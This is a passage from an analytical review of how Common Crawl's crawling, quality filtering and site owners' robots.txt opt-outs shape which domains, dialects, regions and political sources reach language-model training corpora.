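In July 2026 Paris and colleagues applied a refined version to 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025, counting domains instead of URLs. They added a second measure, the discovery curve, which counts the distinct domains seen over consecutive crawls. Containment depends mostly on domains that keep coming back, while the discovery curve depends mostly on newly seen ones. The two measures gave clearly different values for survival and coverage, which would have matched if all domains behaved alike.

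Dividing the urn into two groups removed most of the disagreement. Core domains never disappear and are in every crawl. Shell domains come and go, with their own survival α and coverage c. If κ is the core's share of the urn, the formula becomes

g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^t

As t grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and containment levels off at κ. Both measures put κ at about 0.4.

The core makes up more of each crawl than of the urn, because the crawler takes all of it but only part of the shell. Its share of a crawl is

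μ = κ / (κ + (1 − κ) × c)

An urn holds 100 domains, 40 in the core and 60 in the shell. If, for illustration, the crawler covers half of the shell, it takes 30 of those domains, and the core fills 40 of 70 places, or 57%. With the 78% coverage that Paris and colleagues report for Common Crawl, the core's share is 46%.

Pooling several snapshots reduces this over-representation. If the shell did not change, two crawls that each covered a random half of it would together reach 45 of the 60 shell domains, and the core's share would fall from 57% to 47%. A corpus built from one snapshot therefore has a larger proportion of core domains than one that pools many snapshots and keeps a single copy of each page. However, these are shares of domains, and a core domain can supply far more text than a shell domain.

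The two formulas do not match. Containment is a share of one crawl, and after a long time only that crawl's core domains are certain to return. Containment should therefore level off at μ, the core's share of a crawl, not at κ. If the 0.4 from the containment data is really μ, then with a coverage of 0.78 the core is about 34% of the urn. The discovery curve also gave about 0.4, though Paris and colleagues consider it the less reliable guide to κ. The core is large either way, but "about 40% of domains" is a rough estimate.

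### Why the core does not prove path dependence

The same method gave a core of only 0.06 for the German Academic Web, with a shell survival of 0.62 and a coverage of 0.51. Unlike Common Crawl's crawler, the German one restarts from the same university homepages each time, proceeds breadth-first and ignores centrality. Common Crawl's feedback loop may have created its larger core, but this comparison does not establish that.

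The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the German figures count URLs and the Common Crawl figures count domains. A newspaper that replaces every article within a year would lose all its URLs from the German core but keep its domain in Common Crawl's. The archives also cover different parts of the web, and the German crawls run every six months while Common Crawl's run roughly monthly.

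The German result is more useful as a counterexample, because the crawls show a small core even though no crawl uses the results of the one before. Fixed seeds and long-lived pages are enough to produce persistence without feedback.

Paris and colleagues describe the core in two ways that are hard to reconcile. When they introduce the model, they call core URLs well-linked ones "that any reasonable policy keeps visible", which would make crawl history irrelevant to them. In their discussion, they say the core's size depends on both which sites the operator's policy keeps eligible and how stable those sites are. They add that separating the two effects would require holding one factor fixed while varying the other.

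The core, meaning the sites that appear in every crawl, is good evidence of persistence but not of path dependence, because sites can belong to it for different reasons. A government website that thousands of sites link to will be in every crawl from any starting point. A hobby site may be in every crawl because a search company happened to put it on a list in 2013 and the crawler has followed links around it ever since. The model can't be used to tell these cases apart, so it is safer to assume that the core contains both.

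The size of the core also does not show whose sites are in it. A core with the same mix of languages, regions and politics as the shell would give some sites a lasting advantage without skewing the corpus towards any group.

### Stable ranks

Common Crawl's rankings change slowly as well. To check whether one web graph could be used for snapshots from different dates, Ostendorff compared hosts' ranks in a graph from the winter of 2023–24 with their ranks in later graphs, up to about 15 months afterwards. The rank correlations were between 0.85 and 0.92 for both harmonic centrality and PageRank (1 would mean an identical order), so the ranks are stable enough for that purpose.

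Because rank helps set quotas, a stable ranking can preserve a site's advantage from one year to the next. But 15 months is a short time for judging lock-in. If the correlation with the original ranking kept shrinking to 0.85 of its previous value every 15 months, it would be about 0.52 after five years and 0.27 after ten, so most of the original order would be gone.

The comparison also leaves out some of the hosts that matter most. The correlation includes only hosts ranked in both graphs, so it misses those that appeared in between and those that dropped out because the crawler stopped fetching the pages that linked to them. A complete map of the web would also show stable ranks, since Harvard's website is unlikely to fall behind a small local business's within a year.

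### AI-generated text as a measure of turnover

The spread of AI-generated text can show how fast the contents of a crawl change. Very little text on the web was AI-generated before 2022, so a page that contains such text must have been written or revised since then.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots spanning January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that AI had generated or edited text on about 24% of pages by the end of that period, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures cover pages with at least 500 characters of text.

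On snapshots from before 2022, the main detector of AI writing wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Visokay and colleagues used those snapshots to correct the later estimates. The correction is less reliable for other languages, because the detector caught only 36% of the AI text in a multilingual test set.

At least roughly a quarter of the pages in a 2026 snapshot therefore have text less than about four years old. The true share must be much higher, because people have also written new pages.

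AI text spread fastest among low-ranked domains. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier had AI text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest. The top tier contains about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org, Harvard and the Financial Times. The two lowest tiers, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon, held 70.5% of pages and accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021.

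This fits with a stable core and a changing shell, though the tiers are not the same groups as the core and shell of Paris and colleagues. It also counts against a strong form of lock-in, in which the crawler keeps collecting the same text. But new text can come from old sites. If the hair salon has been in every crawl since 2015 and rewrites its pages with a chatbot, the crawler collects new text from the same site. The study does not separate such sites from sites that are new to the crawl.

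Text can also change while the mix of sources stays much the same. The balance between English and other languages in the sampled pages moved by only a few percentage points from 2019 to 2026, even as AI text spread. Whose perspectives reach a model depends more on lock-in of groups than on lock-in of pages, and page turnover is weak evidence about whether groups are locked in.

### Tests that could separate history from stability

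A convincing test of lock-in would compare what the crawler collected with what it would have collected from a different starting point. Common Crawl's 2017 switch from outside companies' URL lists to its own web graph offers one opportunity to make this comparison.

A test for path dependence would pair sites on the early lists with similar sites that were not, matched by age, size, language and the number of links an independent crawler had found to them. Comparing the make-up of the crawl before and after 2017 would not be enough, because the web and the crawler's rules both changed. If the listed sites had more captures in 2016 but the two groups were level by 2026, the early advantage wore off. A gap that remained would be evidence of path dependence only if the matching were very good, since the companies chose their lists by their own rankings and probably favoured better sites.

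Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, describes tools that would help. Some servers report when a page last changed. In the August 2019 snapshot, about 17% of successful fetches, or some 600 million pages, came with a believable date. If a page last changed in 2014 but first entered the archive in 2019, the crawler had missed it for five years. Its arrival cannot reflect new writing, so it must reflect a change in the crawler's choices or in the links it followed.

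Thompson also found a way to do such studies with less data. Common Crawl divides each snapshot at random into 100 segments, and Thompson compared the mix of file types in each segment with the mix in the whole snapshot. All the segments matched well, so a researcher can study the one or two best matches instead of 98 terabytes of data. This comparison shows that a segment represents its snapshot, but Thompson argues that simple statistical tests can't determine whether the snapshot represents the web, partly because servers generate many pages only on request.

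The most direct test would run the same crawler twice on the same web from different seeds, carry each run's ranking over from one crawl to the next, and measure whether the two collections converge. Chakrabarti and his colleagues did part of this in 2002, when they started walks and crawls from different topics but didn't carry rankings over. Running the experiment on Common Crawl's own archive would bias the result towards convergence, because both runs would be limited to pages that the original crawler reached. Comparing Common Crawl with another company's crawler would avoid this bias, but the two would differ in their rules as well as their starting points.

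Common Crawl could run a randomised test on the live web when it next receives a donated list of, say, 20,000 seed domains that its crawler has never visited. It could add a random half at once and the other half a year later. The halves would be alike in quality, language and popularity, so any later difference would come from the timing. If sites in the early half still had more captures three years after the late half joined, early inclusion would have had a lasting effect.

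## Selection by the crawler compared with filtering afterwards

Developers filter out most of what a crawler collects, often more than 90%, as Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) note in *CRAW4LLM*. A site that gained a lasting advantage from crawl history could still lose it during this filtering.

A page can be missing from a corpus because no crawler fetched it or because a developer filtered it out. The finished corpus looks the same either way, but filtering is much easier to reverse, because the developer can run a better filter on the stored snapshot. Recovering a page the crawler skipped means fetching it from the live web, where it may no longer exist. If addresses disappear at 27% a year, the rate on German university websites, only about half of the skipped pages would still be there after two years.

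C4, the corpus that Google made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, is an example of a recoverable loss. Google published the scripts for making it, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, did so and released three versions:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
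| All filters except the word blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 8% of the documents that had passed the other filters, but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. Anyone can download the version made without the blocklist.

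### Who lost text to the filters

Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in the remaining group. Only 31% of the removed documents they sampled fell into largely sexual clusters, while other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the removed documents mentioning "gay" that the researchers read, 36% were not offensive or sexual.

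These removal rates are large, but the blocklist accounts for little of the scarcity of African American English in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus, and restoring everything the blocklist removed would raise that to only about 0.11%. The audit can't show why both figures are so low. The dialect may have been rare on the web, or the crawler may have missed it. C4's other filters may also have removed it, since one of them requires 99% certainty that a page is in English. The model used to detect the dialect was trained on tweets, so it may fail to recognise the dialect in longer texts.

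Dodge and colleagues also looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages and found that 51.3% were in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted in the United States, there were 34 in India, 1 in the Philippines, 0.6 in Pakistan and 0.3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Crawling, filtering and the market for web hosting all contribute to these figures, since a Lagos newspaper that rents a server in Virginia counts as American.

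OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 by their resemblance to chosen sources rather than by banned words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, training a classifier to distinguish random Common Crawl pages from Wikipedia, books, and pages that had been popular on Reddit. In the Reddit source, 1% of domains supplied 75% of the documents, with British and American news sites at the top. A filter that selects pages resembling these can therefore favour some of the same sites as a link ranking, even though it doesn't use links.

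They then scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. A regression on 968 of the schools linked higher scores to urban areas, expensive homes, educated adults and large schools. Each effect was modest, but they add up. For example, the regression predicts a gap of about 12 percentage points in average score between one school in a fully urban county and another in a fully rural one, if the two also differ in education, home values and size. In this example, 60% of adults near the urban school have degrees, compared with 20% near the rural one, and the urban school has four times the home values and students.

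Together, these features explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles from factually unreliable news outlets scored as well as articles from reliable ones, so high scores did not indicate accuracy.

Gururangan and colleagues collected the newspapers themselves, so their results concern only the filter. Articles with low scores could still be selected, because OpenAI sampled documents according to their scores instead of applying a fixed cut-off.

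Two years later, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reported a broader audit. It covered 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creator, taken from 24 Common Crawl snapshots. The researchers used that page to work out who ran each site and where, then applied ten filters to another page from the same site. Six of the filters test for quality and four test for English.

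For most of the filters, the researchers examined which types of site would keep the largest share of their pages if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, and which would lose the largest share if a developer removed the bottom 10%. With the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, keeping the top 10% would retain 27% of pages from news and media sites, while removing the bottom 10% would eliminate 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites. Sites run by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all the model-based quality filters.

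Lucy and colleagues predicted that organisations would do better than individuals because organisations can pay for editing, but nearly all the filters favoured individuals, even within the same topic. They also unexpectedly found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

Language filters produced some of the clearest regional differences. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many of these pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English but contained product and place names that the filter misclassified as foreign text. Asian sites still scored lower on all the language filters when the researchers controlled for topic.

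| Audit | What the researchers examined | What the result reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues, dialects | C4 with and without its blocklist | The filter |
| Dodge and colleagues, countries | Server locations of pages in finished C4 | The crawl and the filters, plus web hosting |
| Gururangan and colleagues | Newspapers they had collected themselves | The filter |
| Lucy and colleagues | Pages that Common Crawl had already fetched | The filters |

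No row isolates the effect of the crawl. Measuring it would require a list of sites compiled without the crawler's help and a check of which ones the crawler had fetched. The school newspapers would suit this well because their locations and demographics are known, and Common Crawl's index would show whether the crawler captured urban schools' sites more often than rural ones. If it did, rural schools' disadvantages in crawling and filtering would multiply. For example, if a crawler reached 80% of urban newspapers and 40% of rural ones, and a filter then kept half of the urban articles and a third of the rural ones, rural schools' articles would be a third as likely to be included as urban schools' articles.

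### What newer pipelines have changed

The removal rates in these audits are for filters from 2019 to 2023, many of which developers have since replaced or supplemented. Language cut-offs had already loosened by 2023, when RefinedWeb required a language-filter score of 0.65, compared with C4's 0.99, though the two projects used different tools. To filter offensive text, some developers now use trained classifiers, which, unlike blocklists, can in principle consider context. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages.

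Quality filters have changed more. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which tested 16 filters on African American Language, reports that the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, was trained on a language model's ratings of how educational pages were. Classifiers also now cover many more languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages in each language. A Telugu page is then compared only with other Telugu pages, so a classifier that gives Telugu low scores overall cannot remove the language, though it can still favour some Telugu writers over others.

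Keeping only the top tenth of pages makes a classifier's small biases matter more. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same shape, but the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower. A mild filter that keeps 90% of the first group's pages keeps 78% of the second's. With the same classifier and the same bias, a strict filter that keeps 10% of the first group's pages keeps less than 4% of the second's.

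Evidence about whom quality filters exclude lags behind the newer classifiers. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on the 2022 and 2024 audits to describe which communities these filters leave out. The audits remain good evidence that a quality filter can also filter by topic, region and social position, but they don't measure how large the effects are in a corpus built today.

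### Moving the classifier into the crawler

Since developers discard most pages after scoring them, a crawler could save effort by using the scores to decide where to go next. This is the idea of Craw4LLM, which Yu and colleagues developed. It replaces link-based priority in the frontier with a quality classifier, in this case DCLM's:

1. The crawler fetches its seed pages and extracts their links.
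2. It fetches every newly found page and scores it with the classifier.
3. It puts these pages in a queue, ordered by score.
4. It takes the 10,000 highest-scoring pages from the queue, adds them to the dataset and extracts their links.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the dataset has 20 million pages.

Yu and colleagues simulated this on 900 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a stored collection of web pages from a commercial search engine, starting from 10,000 random seed pages. For comparison, they ran one crawler that chose pages by their number of inbound links and another that chose at random. They trained a small language model (411 million parameters) on 20 million pages from each crawl and tested it on 23 tasks. They judged success against a model trained on pages drawn from the top-scoring 10% of the whole collection.

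| How the crawler chose pages | Pages crawled | Score relative to the benchmark model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score (Craw4LLM) | 20 million | 95.3% |
| Random | 20 million | 78.1% |
| Random, then the classifier kept the best half | 40 million | 87.7% |
| Inbound links | 20 million | 69.5% |
| Inbound links, then the classifier kept the best half | 40 million | 83.3% |

Choosing pages by link count did worse than choosing them at random. By extrapolation, the link-based crawler would need 96 million pages to match Craw4LLM, which crawled 21% as many. That often-quoted figure excludes pages that Craw4LLM fetched only to score them. Including them raises it to 48%, or about 46 million pages.

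The result is strong for English benchmarks but less informative about Common Crawl, because the simulated link-based crawler used raw link counts, without harmonic centrality, domain quotas or a bonus for unfetched pages. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, and their crawlers did not revisit pages or wait between requests to the same site.

The operator of a crawler on the live web would also want to avoid fetching 26 million pages only to set them aside. Pezzuti and colleagues, who designed their crawler for web search, estimate a page's quality before fetching it. Under their simpler rule, a new page gets the score of the page where the crawler first found a link to it. Under a second rule, called QMin, each later link from a lower-scoring page lowers the estimate to that page's score. Suppose a council website that scores 0.8 and a cluttered forum that scores 0.2 both link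 to a history blog. QMin gives the blog a priority of 0.2, however good its own text is. Anyone with a low-scoring website could also push a rival down the queue by linking to it.

Both methods work because pages tend to link to others of similar quality. Yu and colleagues found that a page's score correlated with the average scores of pages one and two links away.

### Mixing central and peripheral sites after the crawl

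Links can also help to choose training text once the crawl is over. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, introduced a method called WebGraphMix, which deliberately combines pages from the best-connected and worst-connected hosts in a Common Crawl web graph. Its main measure is betweenness centrality, which is high for hosts that connect other parts of the web:

B(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

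The sum runs over all pairs of other hosts s and t. σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those routes that include v. If there are two shortest routes from s to t and one goes through v, the pair adds 1/2 to v's score. Facebook, YouTube and English Wikipedia have some of the highest scores. A personal writing blog and the website of a performing-arts company are near the bottom.

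Badoni and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each and averaged their accuracy over 23 tasks. An earlier preprint, *Hubs or Fringes?* by Badoni, Chen and Wang, gives the results for every mixture:

| Training pages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 39.8% |
| Central hosts only | 39.4% |
| 75% central, 25% peripheral | 41.0% |
| Half central, half peripheral | 41.4% |
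| 25% central, 75% peripheral | 40.5% |
| Peripheral hosts only | 40.0% |
| Highest DCLM quality scores | 42.3% |
| Half central, half peripheral, combined with quality scores | 43.8% |

The even mixture scored 1.6 points higher than random choice, and adding link position to the quality scores gained 1.5 points over the scores alone. With a different centrality measure, the results followed a less regular pattern as the mixture changed. In models with about 400 million parameters, the best mixture gained only 0.1 points. The benefit is therefore plausible but not yet well established.

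Peripheral hosts alone improved accuracy on science and factual knowledge by 1.2 points, while central hosts alone lowered it by 0.3. So underrepresenting poorly connected sites in a corpus may reduce a model's accuracy even on ordinary English benchmarks. But the study's peripheral hosts are those at the edge of Common Crawl's graph, and their pages had already passed RefinedWeb's filters. WebGraphMix can give more weight to a marginal site only if a crawler has already fetched it.

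### Whether classifier-led crawling would deepen exclusion

A classifier inside the crawler excludes more pages from a low-scoring community of sites than the same classifier applied after the crawl, because the crawler does not follow links from pages it rejects. Suppose a classifier accepts half of the pages in one community and a fifth in another. If a developer applies it after an unrestricted crawl, a page from the first community is 2.5 times as likely to enter the corpus as a page from the second.

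Now suppose the crawler follows links only from accepted pages, and can reach a particular page only through a chain of two others in the same community. The chance that all three pass is 12.5% in the first community and 0.8% in the second, so the ratio between the communities grows from 2.5 to about 16. This is an extreme case, since many pages have several inbound links, which make them less likely to drop out. The effect would be greatest for communities whose sites link mostly to one another, which also fare worst under link-based ranking.

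In Craw4LLM's simulation, nearly every page the crawler chose was in the top-scoring tenth of the collection until it had collected about 13 million pages. Its accuracy then began to fall because it could no longer find enough top-scoring pages through the links it had followed, although more than 75 million of the 90 million remained. Yu and colleagues think this likely happened because the collection lacks many of the real web's links, but some of the missing pages may have been reachable only through low-scoring ones.

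Craw4LLM's exclusion of pages can be partly reversed. The crawler has to fetch a page to score it, so an operator could store all 46 million pages instead of only the chosen 20 million. A developer with a different classifier could then use the rejected pages and follow their links later. This would not be possible for pages that a crawler using QMin or the simpler rule never fetched.

The argument is weaker for a company that crawls only for itself. If it would have filtered out the low-scoring pages anyway, it loses little today by not fetching them, apart from the good pages they link to. It loses more if it later changes its mind about quality. A shared archive has this problem from the start because its users disagree about quality. For example, DCLM's classifier and one of Nemotron-CC's score many pages differently and tend in opposite directions on language. If Common Crawl used either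 classifier to guide its crawler, it would be choosing for users who prefer the other, and for researchers who don't train models at all.

A crawler that prioritizes sites by link centrality also leaves sites out, with less demonstrated benefit for training. Ostendorff cites the Craw4LLM results and an earlier test in which DCLM's developers divided documents into five groups by PageRank and found that no group was better for training than a random sample. Nobody has compared which communities each method of selection would leave out.

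The two methods probably disadvantage somewhat different sites. A popular forum whose members write in dialect might rank high by links but score low with a classifier, while a carefully written local newspaper with few inbound links might score well with the classifier but rank low by links. A crawler that accepted pages on either measure would mainly leave out sites that do badly on both. Ostendorff suggests a similar combination, in which centrality guides the search for new sites and sampled quality determines how deeply to crawl them, but has not tested it.

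Reserving a small part of the crawl for exploration would protect some of the remaining sites. A tenth of Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot would be 216 million pages, enough for about five pages from each of 40 million hosts. The crawler could still use a classifier to choose the other 90%, but it would have to follow links from the reserved pages regardless of their scores. If it followed only the highest-scoring links, the reserve would add pages from neglected sites without leading the crawler to the sites they link to.

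## Sites that block crawlers, and the political balance of sources

Crawl schedules and quality filters act on a site without its owner's involvement, but owners can also restrict crawlers themselves through the robots.txt file at the root of their site. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* and its blog, an owner needs only two lines to keep Common Crawl out. "User-agent: CCBot" names the crawler, and "Disallow: /" closes every page to it. The owner could instead close only some folders, ask the crawler to wait longer between requests, or write one rule for all crawlers.

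Crawlers can ignore a site's crawling rules, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two tests in which the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta followed them. Some site owners don't rely on this and set up their servers to refuse requests from particular crawlers.

### What a block does to later crawls

If a regional newspaper blocks CCBot in January, the next crawl fetches none of its pages. New articles stop reaching the archive, but those already captured stay in the old snapshots. The newspaper's outgoing links remain in the web graph until the three-month window behind the graph contains no crawl from before the block. A village club whose only inbound link came from the newspaper then has no centrality score and falls to the lowest quota.

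The newspaper's rank barely falls, because links to it from other sites still count. If the owner lifts the block two years later, the newspaper can return with a high quota immediately. Articles that went offline in the meantime are lost, and the crawler may have to rediscover the club's site.

So a block also harms neighbouring sites whose owners never chose it. Nobody seems to have measured this harm. It should be negligible for sites with many inbound links and greatest for those that depend on the local press for links.

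### How quickly news sites closed

Few sites blocked AI crawlers before mid-2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the change through robots.txt files that the Internet Archive saved between January 2016 and April 2024. The study covered 14,000 domains that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, another open training corpus. About 4,000 were the domains with the most text in each corpus, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains that appear in all three. The study counted a domain's text as restricted if the owner had fully blocked at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

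The share of text in the three corpora that came from domains that block crawlers rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. For news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

Common Crawl lost less text than these figures suggest, because they include text closed to at least one crawler. Owners of the largest C4 domains had closed 25.9% of their text to OpenAI, 13.3% to Common Crawl and only 4.1% to Meta. Owners have to name each crawler they want to block, and many name only the best known, so each developer's crawler can reach a somewhat different set of sources.

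Many more owners object to crawling in their terms of service, the legal conditions for using a site. These terms restricted 45–55% of the text, but most crawlers ignore them. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that follow robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media towards the sites of organisations and shops.

Sites continued to block Common Crawl after that audit ended. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 4.8% of reputable news sites blocked CCBot in September 2023, 32.8% in January 2024 and 48.3% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose only from 1.0% to 3.1%.

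### Which outlets block

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an organisation that grades news outlets by hand for political leaning and factual accuracy. They compared 3,369 reputable outlets, which MBFC rates as highly factual and at most mildly partisan, with 710 misinformation sites, which it rates as low in factual reporting and credibility. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable outlets fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

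In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites, as measured by Google's Chrome browser. Of these sites, 10.6% disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot and 9.5% disallowed CCBot. Popular sites blocked crawlers more often, with 25.2% of the top thousand disallowing GPTBot. The researchers then examined 3,668 news outlets with MBFC ratings and about 15,200 domains that an earlier project had scored by audience, after linking half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registration records. On that scale, −1 means that only Democrats shared links to a domain, +1 means that only Republicans did, and anything beyond 0.5 in either direction counts as hyperpartisan.

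| Group | Share that blocks GPTBot |
|---|---|
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| Politically neutral (MBFC) | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning (MBFC) | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning (MBFC) | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting (MBFC) | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting (MBFC) | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting (MBFC) | 3.7% |
| Balanced audience | 18.5% |
| Hyperpartisan left audience | 7.3% |
| Hyperpartisan right audience | 7.0% |

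On both measures, outlets in the political center block crawlers more often than those at either end of the spectrum. Outlets that MBFC rates as left-leaning block nearly five times as often as those it rates as right-leaning, but when outlets are grouped by audience, the hyperpartisan left and right groups block at nearly the same rate.

The audience score also covers far more than political media. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for word pairs unusually common on domains with hyperpartisan audiences. They found "Grants" with "NIH" (the US medical research agency) and "Student" with "Yale" on the left, and "Jesus" with "God" on the right. A university or a church can evidently count as hyperpartisan because of who shares its pages. More text from such domains would change the perspectives in a corpus without necessarily adding propaganda.

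In September 2022, domains with balanced audiences and those with skewed audiences blocked CCBot at similar rates (2.6% and 3.0%), so the gap between them opened after AI companies announced their crawlers.

Politics may have little to do with the decision to block. Outlets that MBFC rates as neutral and factual include many professional newspapers, which have a reason to withhold their text because they sell subscriptions or advertising. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, 24.6% of the largest domains had a paywall, compared with 1.6% of the random sample. A campaign site that wants to spread its message gains nothing by blocking. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that popularity alone did not explain the difference between reputable and misinformation sites, but they have not yet examined the effects of size and business model.

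The difference in actual access may also be smaller than robots.txt files suggest. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request. Under an older name, Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. The researchers did not repeat the test with CCBot.

### The change in FineWeb from 2020 to 2025

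If moderate outlets close their sites and partisan ones stay open, a corpus built from new crawls should become more partisan. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the parts of FineWeb that come from 2020 and 2025 crawls, each with more than 170 billion tokens:

| Source of the text | 2020 | 2025 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High factual reporting (MBFC) | 0.46% | 0.26% | −41.3% |
| Hyperpartisan right, news outlets | 19.3% | 24.8% | +28.8% |
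| Hyperpartisan left, news outlets | 18.9% | 22.4% | +18.6% |
| Hyperpartisan on either side, by audience | 27.7% | 31.0% | +12.1% |

The paper doesn't give the denominators for these rows, but they can't all be shares of the same total. Hyperpartisan news outlets are very unlikely to have written 38% of the English web in 2020, so the partisan figures are probably shares of the text from rated domains only.

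The paper's discussion section reports larger shifts than its results section. In the discussion, text from hyperpartisan domains increases by 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right between the periods before and after 2023, while text from balanced domains falls by 11.3%. If these groups make up all the text, the hyperpartisan share must have started at roughly 17–21%, but the results section gives 27.7%. The discussion must use a different calculation, which the paper does not show. The smaller figures in the results section are safer to use because they come with starting and final shares.

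Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report the change "without inferring causation", but by a rough calculation, blocking could account for most of it. If blocks removed 18.5% of the text from domains with balanced audiences and 7% from hyperpartisan ones, the hyperpartisan share would rise from 27.7% to about 30.4%, close to the 31.0% observed. If the 48% of reputable news sites that blocked CCBot in early 2025 held an average amount of text, losing them would cut the share of highly factual sources from 0.46% to about 0.24%, compared with the 0.26% observed.

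The agreement is encouraging, but it could be a coincidence. Sites that block crawlers tend to be large, so losing them should have had a bigger effect than this calculation allows for. Between 2020 and 2025, Common Crawl's rankings also changed, some outlets closed, and others published more. Yearly figures would help separate these causes, since later blocks could not have caused a shift that had already happened by 2022.

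The same study also found that the share of FineWeb text passing the educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, contrary to what publishers' warnings about AI training would lead one to expect. The withdrawal of news sites has not made the crawl less educational by this measure, which does not assess political balance or accuracy.

### Who decides to opt out

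Often the owner of a site that blocks crawlers did not make that decision. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled every domain that Common Crawl had recorded under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German country codes, and reached 3.4 million sites. The share that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda compared these sites' files with the templates of web-hosting companies and shop platforms to find out who had written the files.

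In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs were platform defaults, and in Slovakia 71%. Nearly all of these came from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Common Crawl's archived copies show that Shoptet's opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026, apparently in a single software release. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84%. Opt-outs that a platform sets by default reach 60–95% of its sites, while those that owners have to switch on reach at most 2.1%.

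One company's setting can therefore change the status of thousands of sites within weeks. Shoptet's line permits search and prohibits AI training, but it does not block crawlers. Common Crawl can still fetch the shops, so the opt-out works only if developers look for it when they build a corpus. Cloudflare, which relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, offers a ready-made robots.txt that does block CCBot.

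To measure what a list of sites from Common Crawl leaves out, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry's full list of 493,505 .sk domains. Common Crawl's three most recent crawls had recorded only 2,254 of them.

| Reachable Slovak sites | Number | Opt out of AI training | Block CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Common Crawl's list | 2,010 | 2.94% | 0.35% |
| Not on the list | 5,777 | 4.78% | 2.75% |

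An estimate of the Slovak opt-out rate based on Common Crawl's list would be about a third too low. Lawenda acknowledges that this is close to true by definition, since a crawler cannot record a site that blocks it. Opt-outs that don't name CCBot are about equally common on and off the list.

Ordinary Slovak sites are missing from the crawl much more often because the crawler didn't find them than because they blocked it. Only about 160 of the 5,777 missing sites block CCBot in robots.txt. The other 97% are missing for other reasons, such as a lack of inbound links or of room in the crawl, though a few may block the crawler in ways that don't appear in robots.txt.

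In the five countries, sites on a list of the world's most popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites. Although blocks remove few sites from a crawl, they remove many of those that link-based ranking would favour most.

### Old captures and removal requests

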